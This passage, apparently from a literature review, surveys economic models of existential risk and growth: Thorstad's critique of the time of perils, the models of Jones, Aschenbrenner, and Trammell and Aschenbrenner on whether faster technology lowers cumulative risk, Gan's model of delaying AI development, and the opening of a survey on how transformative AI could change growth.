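The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and cannot exceed v. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, and it can be very large. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v. If the later risk is 0.01%, the benefit is 160v. With a later risk of 0.1%, however, the benefit falls to 2.8v if the danger lasts ten centuries and to 0.4v if it lasts twenty, because humanity would probably not survive long enough to reach safety.

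The second term also shows how short the dangerous period has to be for pessimism to strengthen the case for safety work. As r rises, r × (1 − r)^(N−1) increases until r reaches 1/N and then decreases. More risk therefore makes safety work more valuable up to a risk of 50% per century if the danger lasts two centuries, but only up to 10% if it lasts ten. At Thorstad's 20%, a further increase in risk strengthens the case only if the danger lasts less than five centuries.

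Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon. Future technology may be more destructive than ours, and he finds the usual reasons for optimism too weak. He doubts that risk would fall far enough if humanity became wiser and more united. A country with 5% of the world's population would have at most twenty times as many people to care about if it came to act for everyone, and Thorstad thinks risk must fall by a much larger factor. The increase would be smaller still for China and India, which each have more than 15% of the world's population. Settling other planets, another common reason for optimism, would give little protection against hostile AI or engineered diseases. He takes economic growth more seriously, but questions whether societies could or would buy enough safety as they became richer.

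When Harris (2023), in *Summary*, presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter writing as Larks objected that Thorstad had left out the most important reason, since most people who believe the danger is temporary expect advanced AI to end it. Thorstad mentions this possibility only in a footnote, where he says that it raises questions too difficult to settle in a paper. Another commenter, titotal, defended the omission but eventually agreed that the subject deserved more than a footnote. An earlier version, Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, explicitly limits itself to rejecting arguments for a temporary danger that do not appeal to AI.

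Wei Dai, also commenting on Harris's summary, asked what could keep risk at 10% per century for ever. He thought an advanced civilization could build defences against every known threat, and that eventually there would be no new technologies to surprise it. He put the chance that some threat has no affordable defence at perhaps 20%. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer working on AI, disagreed because he expected AI systems to remain a recurring danger as long as they were much more intelligent than people.

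*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues more generally against assuming a constant extinction rate. Nuclear war is a state risk, which grows the longer a society is exposed to it. Developing superintelligent AI may be a transition risk, which ends once people have survived the change. Superintelligence may also be impossible, and we would not face that uncertainty afresh each century. Treating all three as a constant yearly hazard exaggerates the chance that one of them eventually destroys us.

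The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. Even the lower figure makes a large difference to Thorstad's result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a risk of 20% per century falls to 0.01% after two centuries, and a 95% chance that it stays at 20% for ever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v in the first case and 0.1v in the second, or about 8v on average. With a 0.5% chance of safety, the average is only 0.9v. A reader asked why the figure should be 5% and not 0.5% or 50%. The reply was that 5% was a subjective judgement, though 0.5% seemed too low.

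All these calculations also assume that people who escape extinction this century have the same prospects as any other survivors. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* pointed out that this need not be true. A policy could remove all the risk over the next ten years yet postpone a catastrophe by only one second. With 10 billion people alive, that would add 317 years of human life, however long and safe the future might otherwise have been.

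## How did existential risk enter models of economic growth?

Thorstad considered economic growth the most serious reason, apart from AI, to expect the danger to end. The idea comes from models in which a society chooses how much risk to run and revises that choice as it gets richer. Aschenbrenner based the best-known of these models on Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), in which some technologies kill people, others save them, and society decides how hard to pursue each kind. Jones already had existential risk in mind in a 2010 draft of the paper, which opened with the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. Jones suggested that if war had come, the costs of the previous 30 years of innovation might have outweighed the benefits.

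### The Russian roulette model

In the simplest version, which Jones set out in a 2013 draft, each generation lives for one period and inherits a level of consumption, c. Its only decision is whether to do research. With probability 1 − π, research succeeds and raises consumption by a fraction g. With probability π, it causes a disaster that kills everyone in that generation. A generation that does no research keeps the consumption it inherited and faces no danger. If the utility of being dead is zero, research is worth the risk when (1 − π) × u(c(1 + g)) is greater than u(c), which is approximately

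g > π/(1 − π) × u(c)/(u′(c)c).

The last fraction is the value of a life-year, v, with the "year" now being one period. Suppose research raises consumption by 2% and has a 0.1% chance of disaster. With v at 6, the right-hand side is 0.6%, so the generation should go ahead. But v rises as people get richer, and research stops being worthwhile once v reaches about 20. With γ = 2, this happens when consumption is about three times today's level. With logarithmic utility, growth also ends, but in this example only when people are about a million times richer than today.

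If γ is below 1, v levels off as consumption grows. Research can then remain worthwhile for ever, and if the disaster is extinction, it will eventually happen.

Jones's 2010 draft also let society choose how fast to grow, with a death rate proportional to the growth rate. With γ at 1 or above, each richer generation chose slower growth than the last, until growth reached zero.

Both versions assume that only new discoveries are dangerous, so a society that stops inventing is perfectly safe, whatever weapons it already has. They also assume that research cannot make a society safer.

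### Adding research that saves lives

Jones's main model drops the dangerous discoveries and adds a life-saving sector, which makes goods such as medicines, seatbelts and pollution filters. The death rate is h^(−β), where h is the amount of life-saving goods per person and β now measures how strongly they reduce deaths. The planner divides people among four jobs: making consumption goods, making life-saving goods, and inventing new varieties of each. The direction of research is therefore a choice within the model, which economists call directed technical change.

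That choice depends on two effects. Each 1% increase in life-saving goods cuts the death rate by β%, which leaves fewer deaths to prevent. Once people are rich, each 1% increase in consumption raises the value of a life, relative to consumption, by about (γ − 1)%. If γ is greater than 1 + β, the second effect is stronger and the planner keeps moving workers and scientists into the life-saving sector. If γ is less than 1 + β, the planner moves them out of it.

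Consumption still grows in the first case, though more slowly than it could. The gap depends on k, the growth in output per person that research can sustain in the long run for each 1% of population growth. With k = 1, γ = 2 and β = 0.25, consumption grows half as fast as it could. Total output does not slow, because it includes life-saving goods. Unlike in the roulette model, consumption growth never has to stop, because the death rate depends on how much protection people have and not on how fast they invent things.

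Jones estimated β from American data. Between 1960 and 2007, death rates fell by 1.2% a year while health spending rose by 4.1% a year after inflation, which gives a β of about 0.3. This is probably too high, because it assumes that health spending caused the whole decline. Even with a β of 0.3, a γ above 1.3 would be enough to shift research towards saving lives. Groom and Maddison's estimate of 1.5 for Britain is above 1.3, but the average of 1 that Elminejad and colleagues found in economics contexts is below it.

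Research has moved in the direction the model implies for a high γ. Health accounted for about 7% of American research and development in 1960 and about 25% in 2007. The share of American patents that went to drugs and medical equipment rose from around 4% in 1963 to more than 13% in 1999. Jones cautions that health research includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer roads, and that other causes could explain the trend. The trend is even weaker as evidence about extinction, because a patient who pays for a new drug gets most of the benefit, while someone who pays to prevent a nuclear war shares the benefit with everyone on Earth.

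### When consumption creates the danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner adapted the two-sector model to existential risk in 2019, when he was a summer fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Global Priorities Institute issued a version as a working paper in 2020. In Jones's main model, consumption is harmless and each person buys their own protection. Aschenbrenner made consumption dangerous and let the danger depend on the size of the whole economy, since the climate responds to total emissions and a nuclear winter would depend on the total number of warheads. His hazard function is

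δ = constant × C^ε/H^β,

where C is the total production of consumption goods and H is the total production of safety goods, which include secure laboratories, locks on nuclear weapons and work on AI safety. A 1% rise in C raises the hazard rate by ε%, and a 1% rise in H lowers it by β%.

The scale effect, ε − β, is the percentage change in the hazard rate when both kinds of production grow by 1%. Aschenbrenner used ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3 in his simulations. With those values, doubling both kinds of production raises the hazard rate by about 7%. If both grew by 2% a year, the hazard rate would double roughly every 350 years.

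The composition need not stay the same, however. If V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of current consumption, the planner chooses

workers in safety/workers in consumption = βδV/(1 − εδV).

The numerator is the gain from extra safety, and the denominator is the gain from extra consumption minus the danger it creates. Jones valued a remaining American life at 180 years of consumption, so V is 180. At a hazard rate of 0.1%, the planner would then put about 5.5% of workers into safety. If V rose to 1,000 at the same hazard rate, the share would rise to a third. A similar rule governs the allocation of scientists, so wealth changes the direction of research as well as the use of existing technology.

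This planner is impatient, but wealth can partly substitute for patience. With γ = 1.5, doubling consumption raises V by as much as cutting the rate of pure time preference from 2% to 1.41%. The equivalent cut is to 0.25% with γ = 4, but only to 1.87% with γ = 1.1.

### How the scale effect decides the outcome

If ε is less than β, safety goods lower the hazard rate more strongly than consumption goods raise it. Growth then reduces the hazard rate even if society never devotes a larger share of its resources to safety. The rate falls quickly enough to keep cumulative risk finite, so humanity has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

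If ε is greater than β and the shares stay fixed, the hazard rate rises as the economy grows, which leads to disaster. The planner can prevent this by moving workers into safety work, but the value of life rises fast enough for the hazard rate to fall to zero only if γ is above 1. With a lower γ, the planner only holds the rate steady, and a catastrophe eventually occurs.

There is also a point beyond which safety work alone cannot contain the hazard rate. Suppose nearly everyone works on safety and the population grows by n% a year. Better safety technology lowers the hazard rate by βkn% a year, while the growing scale of the economy raises it by (ε − β)n%. The hazard rate therefore rises if (ε − β)/β is greater than k. Halting population growth would not help, because progress in safety technology would halt too. Society could still contain the hazard rate by letting consumption shrink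 for ever, but people would eventually become so poor that they would prefer to be dead.

| Scale effect | Fixed share of resources for safety | Planner with γ of 1 or less | Planner with γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε < β | Hazard rate falls to zero | Hazard rate falls to zero | Hazard rate falls to zero |
| ε > β, with (ε − β)/β < k | Hazard rate rises without limit | Hazard rate settles above zero; catastrophe is certain | Hazard rate eventually falls to zero |
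| (ε − β)/β > k | Hazard rate rises without limit | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain |

Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably greater than β. Over the past century, output and human-made risk have both grown enormously, even though people seem to devote a larger share of output to safety than before nuclear weapons and climate policy existed. But he found no good data on safety spending. In *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, Holness-Tofts and Snodin point out that a proper estimate would also need a history of the hazard rate, which they consider nearly impossible to obtain.

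This matters because plausible parameter values are uncomfortably close to the hopeless case. Aschenbrenner cites a range of 0.5 to 2 for k, and recent evidence that ideas are getting harder to find favours the lower end. At k = 0.5, his values of ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3 leave humanity with a chance of survival, but raising ε to 0.5 would make catastrophe certain. He concentrates on the middle case partly because no action in the hopeless case can change the chance of surviving for ever. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether that was the right test, since a doomed civilization might still last for millions of years and have good reason to try to last longer. Aschenbrenner agreed that such cases needed more thought.

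### The simulated path

For the simulation, Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, pure time preference at 2% and population growth at 1%. He chose the remaining numbers so that the model would resemble the present, with a life-year worth four years of consumption, consumption growth of about 1% a year, and 95% of workers in the consumption sector. In the model, today's hazard rate is 0.1%, the figure Stern's team had assumed. He describes the simulation as an illustration, not a formal calibration.

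The result is an existential risk Kuznets curve, named after a similar pattern some economists see in pollution. The hazard rate starts low and rises with the economy. As people become richer, the planner moves workers into safety, and later scientists too, but for a long time the scale effect is stronger. Eventually the hazard rate peaks and declines towards zero. The probability of never having a catastrophe from today onward is 19.3%.

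That probability depends heavily on the assumed 0.1%. Halving the whole curve would raise the chance of survival to 44%, and doubling it would lower the chance to about 4%. The curve's shape is the more important result, but it's hard to test. The hazard rate keeps rising for centuries from now, so people alive today would see much the same evidence even if it never fell.

### Why stagnation could be worse than growth

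Aschenbrenner then raised population growth from 1% to 2% for 30 years. In this model more people produce more ideas, so the change represents anything that makes the economy permanently larger. The hazard rate at first rises faster than before, and someone observing it for hundreds of years could conclude that growth had made the world more dangerous. But people also become rich sooner, so they want more safety sooner, and the hazard rate starts falling earlier. Cumulative risk falls from about 1.65 to 1.57, and the chance of survival rises from 19.3% to 20.8%.

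Stagnation has the opposite effect. If the economy stops growing on the way up the curve, the hazard rate stays where it is and risk continues to accumulate. During a 200-year pause at today's hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity would have an 18% chance of destroying itself. If growth then resumed its old path, humanity's overall chance of survival would be 15.8%, down from 19.3% without the pause.

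Growth improves the chance of survival only if the gain in wealth lasts. Aschenbrenner also simulated a boom, with 2% population growth for 40 years followed by none for another 40, which left the long-run population unchanged. The boom reduced the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points, because society ran the extra risk without becoming richer in the long run.

### Does the danger come from what we have or what we discover?

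Aschenbrenner's forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, drew objections soon after he shared the draft. One reader asked why the graphs covered so many centuries when people worried about AI usually consider the next 20 to 100 years. In his simulation, faster growth only increases the danger over the next century, so if advanced AI determines humanity's fate within that time, the later benefits will never arrive. Someone else replied that other parameters, especially faster growth, could produce the same curve over decades. Those parameters would preserve the curve's shape, but Aschenbrenner's estimate of a 1.5-point gain comes from the version that spans centuries.

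The same reader raised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys civilization. Faster growth means drawing the balls sooner but need not change how many are black. Another commenter compared the problem to getting wet in the rain. Running keeps you drier because you spend less time outside, but if the raindrops hung motionless, you would hit the same number at any speed. Growth gets us through a state risk faster, as running does in falling rain. A transition risk is more like the motionless drops, and speed helps only if people also become better prepared for the next discovery.

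How much a pause would help therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from technology that already exists. The reader thought that stopping growth would remove most of the risk, because Ord's estimates for this century consist largely of risks from technology that doesn't yet exist. A defender of the model agreed that the hazard rate should also depend on experiments that might go wrong, but argued that the current risk comes mostly from things like existing nuclear weapons, so a halt might reduce the rate from 1% to 0.8% per century. Both could be right, because a halt might do little for safety this year and still prevent a large increase in risk later in the century.

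A related objection, which Harris reports Thorstad also made, was that the model ties risk to the production of goods and not to technology. Once someone knows how to build a dangerous AI, it may matter little whether there is one copy or a hundred. Holness-Tofts and Snodin answer that knowing how to build a nuclear weapon harms nobody until someone builds one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner later made the hazard rate depend directly on technology.

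### Would rival countries pay for safety?

The model also assumes a planner who acts for the whole world. Aschenbrenner admitted that real governments probably spend too little on existential safety, because every country benefits from it whether or not it pays. He defended the assumption as a rough guide to what institutions might achieve over centuries, and as a limit on what even perfect institutions could do for an impatient public.

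Carl Shulman thought this assumption removed the main problem. *Book Review* (2021), an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes at length his description of such a world. It would have prepared well enough after the SARS outbreak to stop COVID-19, and would be spending far more on renewable energy research and AI safety. Its companies and governments would feel no competitive pressure to impose risks on everyone else.

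Part of Shulman's objection concerns free-riding, and the allocation formula gives a rough estimate of its effect. If the world consisted of twenty equal countries, each concerned only with its own people, each would get a twentieth of the benefit from its safety spending. It would therefore put about 0.3% of its workers into safety instead of the planner's 5.5%. With Aschenbrenner's γ and an unchanged hazard rate, people would have to become almost 200 times richer before these countries chose 5.5%. Growth would still raise the share they put into safety, but an existential catastrophe could easily happen before it reached that level.

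Rivalry is a harder problem, because greater wealth may not push countries towards safety. Shulman argues that a government may pay for war and dangerous technology because it fears being conquered, and that this fear can persist however rich its people become. A country that values its citizens' lives more highly may even want stronger weapons to protect them. He thinks countries could have both high consumption and very low existential risk if they could settle their conflicts and understood the dangers. Trammell, who supervised the project, suggested comparing the value of better international coordination with that of faster growth, which Aschenbrenner's paper had not done.

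COVID-19 provides some evidence for each side. Aschenbrenner noted that countries gave up far more to prevent deaths in 2020 than in the 1918 influenza pandemic, and he attributed the difference to wealth. But most of that sacrifice came after the virus had begun to spread. Shulman complained that governments had failed to pay for preparations beforehand, when safety would have been much cheaper, and an existential catastrophe would leave them no chance to make up for it. Snodin and Holness-Tofts, in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, thought some common objections to the model were weak but others were strong enough that its results should not change anyone's views very much.

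## Can faster technological progress lower total risk?

Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to the production of goods. According to Harris's summary, Thorstad objected that the model therefore gave no strong reason to expect risks from new technology to fall. In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model to make the hazard rate depend on technology itself. They concluded that speeding up all technologies together usually improves humanity's chance of long-term survival. Their argument begins with a world that has no safety policy, then adds a planner who can give up consumption for safety.

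### Adding up risk by level of technology

Suppose that each level of technology, A, has its own hazard rate, δ(A), and that technology advances without limit. Then

cumulative risk = ∫₀^∞ δ(Aₜ) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches level A, and the second integral runs from today's level upwards. The first integral adds up risk year by year. The second adds it up level by level, multiplying the hazard rate at each level by the time spent there, which is shorter when technology moves faster.

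If a stage of technology has a hazard rate of 0.2% a year and humanity takes 50 years to pass through it, the stage adds 0.1 to cumulative risk, and humanity has about a 90% chance of getting through. If it moves twice as fast, the chance is about 95%. Later stages arrive sooner but are no more dangerous than before, so the gain is permanent.

If the hazard rate never falls fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite, a catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration. A temporary acceleration therefore either raises the chance of survival or leaves it at zero. A permanent acceleration can raise it from zero. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1% a year and is inversely proportional to the level of technology, A. If A doubles over the first century and keeps growing by the same amount every century, cumulative risk is infinite. If A instead follows the square of that path, quadrupling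 in the first century, cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%.

Stagnation raises total risk, because a society that stops at any level of technology with a positive hazard rate stays exposed forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and enough repetitions would eventually end in disaster. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay on technological risk, adds that society would keep changing even if technology stopped advancing.

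### Giving up consumption for safety

None of this gives any reason to think that advanced technology will be safe. If technology has made the world more dangerous until now, people who want to speed it up are merely hoping that the trend will reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for a reason in the choices of a planner who can trade consumption for safety. They measure technology by the consumption it makes possible, and write

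C = Ax and δ = constant × A^α x^β,

where C is actual consumption and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. They can lower x by banning a risky production process, for example, or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. If x stays the same, a 1% advance in technology raises the hazard rate by α%, so technology always makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes.

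Survival requires β to be greater than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate if people consume everything they can. If they keep consumption at its old level, x falls to a half and the hazard rate falls to half its original level. If β were no greater than α, holding consumption steady would not lower the hazard rate, and humanity could survive only by letting consumption shrink towards zero.

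To choose x, the planner weighs an extra 1% of consumption against a β% rise in the hazard rate. Let V be the value of humanity's future, measured in years of current consumption. The planner gives up nothing while β × δ × V is below 1. When people are poor, both δ and V are small, so they adopt every new technology in full and the hazard rate rises. Once the product reaches 1, the planner lowers x just enough to keep it there, which means that

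δ = 1/(βV).

From then on, the hazard rate falls as V rises. This produces an existential risk Kuznets curve even though every new technology is dangerous in itself.

The chance of long-term survival depends on how fast V grows, which depends on the curvature of utility, γ. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so the value of the future in units of utility eventually levels off. But an extra 1% of consumption adds less and less utility as people get richer, so V keeps growing exponentially and the hazard rate falls exponentially. If γ is 1, V grows only in proportion to time. If γ is below 1, the value of an extra 1% of consumption grows as fast as the value of the future, so V levels off. The table uses α = 1, β = 2, potential growth of 2% and pure time preference of 2%.

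| γ | Long-run hazard rate | Chance of never having a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | Zero |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t, to about 0.1% after 1,000 years | Zero |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% of itself each year | Above zero |
| 2 | Falls by 0.67% of itself each year | Above zero |

With a γ below 1, faster growth can shorten humanity's future. A society that stopped growing when its annual hazard rate was 0.1% would last another 1,000 years on average. If it kept growing with γ = 0.5, its hazard rate would approach 0.5%, at which the average is 200 years. Existing estimates don't settle whether γ is above 1.

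Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism. It does show that risk can fall when technology rather than consumption is the source of danger. But people in the model still gain safety by giving up consumption, and the result requires those sacrifices to reduce danger faster than technology adds to it. Nobody has measured α and β for engineered pathogens or advanced AI. If a single laboratory could cause a catastrophe no matter how much everyone else gave up, Thorstad's criticism would still apply.

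### What the simulation implies

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ = 1.5 and the other values in the table. The simulation can be read as starting in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, which puts the present at year 75. At that point in the simulation, a life-year is worth four years of consumption and the hazard rate is about 0.1%. The rate rises to nearly 0.18% over the next 25 years and then declines. The chance of surviving forever from today is about 65%.

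Aschenbrenner's earlier simulation used the same hazard rate for today and gave 19.3%, but its hazard rate kept rising for centuries instead of peaking within a generation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α, β and the constant partly so that the peak would come at around year 100 and be easy to see on a graph, so the 65% is an illustration and not a forecast. About nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk still comes after this early peak, because the hazard rate declines slowly.

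A century after the peak, that decline requires people to give up more than two-thirds of what they could consume. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate of the relevant sacrifices because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. Until the peak, however, the planner in their model gives up nothing. They acknowledge that this is unappealing, and point out that a small change to the hazard function would let some sacrifices begin earlier without changing the long run.

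They then suppose that technology jumps ahead by ten years today, which makes it 22% more advanced. Humanity skips ten years of risk at a little over 0.1% a year, so cumulative risk falls by 0.011 and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain takes a long time to appear. The leap immediately raises the hazard rate by 22%, and raises the chance of a catastrophe within 15 years from about 1.9% to 2.3%. With these numbers, the leap makes a catastrophe more likely over any period shorter than about a century. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner noted when they presented the paper in January 2025, people who worry about the short term may have reason to slow technology down, while people who care only about humanity's long-term survival do not.

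An acceleration that lasts for a while has a further advantage over a sudden leap. People who expect to be much richer soon have more to lose, so the planner starts giving up more consumption to reduce risk before the extra wealth arrives.

As in Aschenbrenner's model, greater wealth can partly substitute for patience in the planner's choices, but the two affect the hazard rate differently. After the peak, doubling the level of technology lowers the hazard rate by about 13% in the simulation, because dangers from the new technology offset much of the extra caution. Halving the rate of pure time preference eventually lowers it by about 43%.

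Slowing growth can be enough to eliminate humanity's chance of surviving for ever. Suppose the growth rate of technology declines over time as k/t, so that with k = 5 it is 5% in year 100 and 0.5% in year 1,000. With the simulation's other values, humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if k is greater than 5. Otherwise, people become richer too slowly for the hazard rate to fall fast enough.

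### When discovery itself is dangerous

The argument so far concerns only state risk. Transition risk comes from developing something new, such as a dangerous virus in a laboratory or an AI system with unknown and immediate effects. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of technological development and ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to it. If policy doesn't change, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of years spent in each stage, so the risk of passing through a stage is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

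If ζ = 1, each experiment has the same chance of ending in disaster regardless of how many others are under way. Ten experiments with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of about 9.6%, whether they are spread over five years or twenty. Jones's Russian roulette model and his model of AI risk both work this way. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when they happen together, perhaps because inspectors can't keep up, so faster development raises total risk.

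When technology develops faster, an optimal planner gives up more consumption. The table shows how a brief doubling of speed changes the risk of the stage given this response, using the simulation's γ and β.

| ζ | Change in risk if policy does not respond | Change in risk if the planner is already making sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | −50% | −50% |
| 0.5 | −29% | −46% |
| 1 | None | −43% |
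| 1.5 | +41% | −38% |
| 2 | +100% | −34% |

When the planner responds, acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in this case. If γ were 3, the limit would fall to 2. With a higher γ, each further cut in consumption reduces utility more, so the planner responds less to the extra danger.

These results apply only once the planner has begun to give up consumption. Before then, acceleration helps only if ζ is below 1, even under optimal policy. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the planner doesn't do so for another 25 years, so the less favourable column applies today.

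The planner's advantage also depends on safety measures that protect against several dangers at once. Suppose that halving consumption for a year halves the risk of every experiment that year. People must then make this sacrifice twice if two experiments take place in different years, but only once if both take place in the same year. Testing wastewater for new diseases works like this because the same tests can detect an accident at any laboratory, whereas protective equipment doesn't because every laboratory needs its own. Where people must repeat the safety effort for each experiment, running experiments together saves nothing, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula overstates the benefit of speed.

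With pure transition risk, a permanent halt is safer than any amount of growth, because the dangerous experiments never happen. When ζ = 1, a delay does not lower total risk, because people eventually run the same experiments, so the argument for stopping a technology permanently gives little support for developing it more slowly.

### How fast is safest?

In December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner revised the paper to ask what growth rate would minimise cumulative risk. They criticised earlier economists for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. If any dangerous technology already exists, they argued, the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster progress both raises consumption and lowers risk.

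*On "Existential Risk and Growth"*, from the business newsletter 2PM (2026), quotes a passage explaining why the safest growth rate may be finite. If the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk while reducing state risk. The safest rate balances the two, and it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

A simple case shows what the balance depends on. Suppose that state risk adds a fixed amount to the hazard rate and that transition risk rises with the square of the growth rate (ζ = 2). Doubling growth then halves the total state risk of passing through a stage but doubles its total transition risk. The sum is smallest when

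safest growth rate = current growth rate × √(state hazard/transition hazard),

with both hazards measured at the current growth rate. If growth is 2% and the two hazards are equal, 2% is the safest rate. It is 4% if the transition hazard is a quarter of the state hazard, and 0.2% if the transition hazard is a hundred times as large.

The safest rate of growth could therefore be positive but well below today's. Most of Ord's estimated risk for this century comes from technologies that don't yet exist, and if he is right, the transition hazard may be by far the larger of the two. If the danger comes mainly from existing nuclear weapons, the safest rate could be higher than today's. 2PM nevertheless treats the paper as a general case against slowing down, and tells executives that risk "is outrun". That would follow if growth were below its safest rate, but nobody has established that it is.

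### If governments respond badly

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who always makes the best trade-off between consumption and safety, but who need not be more patient than ordinary people. They note that Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider actual policy far from optimal even by the standard of such an impatient planner. The consequences depend on how governments fall short of that standard.

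Suppose governments respond to rising wealth and danger but value humanity's future only a tenth as much as the planner does. With the simulation's other numbers unchanged, the hazard rate would peak about 80 years later, at around 0.9% instead of 0.18%, and the chance of survival would fall from 65% to roughly 10%. Faster growth would still improve that chance, because societies would spend more on safety as they became richer.

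Faster technological progress would not help if governments never responded to the risk. The hazard rate would start at 0.1% a year and keep rising with technology, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving for 135 years if growth were 2% a year, but for only 84 years if it were 4%. Rivalry between countries, which worries Shulman, could produce something like this.

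Governments could also reduce risk at a pace that doesn't depend on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration is then disastrous. In a version with round numbers, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today. After t years, new technology has multiplied it by (1 + t/100)^0.5, while better laws, treaties and safeguards have divided it by (1 + t/100)². Cumulative risk over all time is 0.2, so the chance of survival is 82%. If technology speeds up and its exponent rises from 0.5 to 1.5, but safeguards improve no faster than before, the hazard rate falls so slowly that cumulative risk grows without limit, and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

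### Speeding up some technologies and not others

In the same example, dangerous technologies advance faster than protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result covers only an acceleration that advances every technology equally, and they expect that more selective policies could do better. Promoting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all of biology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly takes Jones's and Aschenbrenner's earlier models to suggest that safety may deserve more weight than faster growth, other things being equal.

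By the simulation's rough estimate, a protective technology that permanently cut the hazard rate by a tenth would raise the chance of survival by nearly 3 percentage points if people kept making the same sacrifices, compared with 0.7 points for the ten-year leap. But the optimal planner would respond to the extra safety partly by consuming more, which would shrink the gain to less than 1 point. Selective development is therefore most valuable when people don't relax their other precautions in response.

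Some readers have applied the general result to AI alone. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to danger. That is correct if the danger comes from living with half-developed AI, but speed makes no difference if each step carries its own fixed risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner did not study speeding up AI without equally speeding up everything that protects people from it. They also say that their paper gives no reason to oppose strict regulation of dangerous technologies, because growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing such regulation sooner.

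In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a case in which delay is much safer. A company divides its computing power between serving customers, developing more capable AI and doing safety research. At full speed, it takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. Gan's alternative is to do safety research first and develop the more capable AI afterwards.

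The delay helps because the company's computing power doubles every six months. A company that starts a year late has four times as much, so it can follow the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even when safety research is less productive than he assumes in his central case. Customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

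Gan agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner that merely stretching the same development over more months prolongs state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. In his model, delay helps when it lets safety knowledge move ahead of capability. But his 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. In his central case, a month with all computing power devoted to safety cuts the hazard by about a fifth. If the true reduction is much smaller, a year's delay will provide little protection. Gan limits the delay because a rival might otherwise take the lead, but his model leaves out how the rival would behave, and a less careful rival could undo much of the benefit.

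## How could transformative AI change growth and wages?

The growth models discussed so far consider policies or shocks that speed up technology by a few years. Machines that could do most human work might speed it up far more. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey what economic theory implies about this possibility. In rich countries, output per person has long grown at a roughly steady rate, and workers have long received a roughly steady share of income, known as the labour share. Trammell and Korinek ask when AI would break either pattern.

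The first version of the survey, Trammell and Korinek (2020), was subtitled "A guide to the vast range of possibilities". It covered models in which AI lowers growth and models in which output becomes infinite in a finite time, though the latter can only describe the economy until land or energy runs short. The September 2025 revision keeps much of this range but reaches a firmer conclusion: under almost any standard assumptions, automating production would greatly raise growth, while automating research alone might not.

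### When machines can make machines

An economy that adds machines but no workers eventually has too few people to use them. How soon this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (machines, buildings and software). If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is one half. Most estimates are below 1, so a shortage of labour limits output. Lasting growth then has to come from technology that makes workers more productive.

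Now suppose that machines can do everything a worker can. Output becomes

Y = AK + BL,

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. Machines can build more machines without any extra people. Once they produce nearly everything,

growth rate = sA − d,

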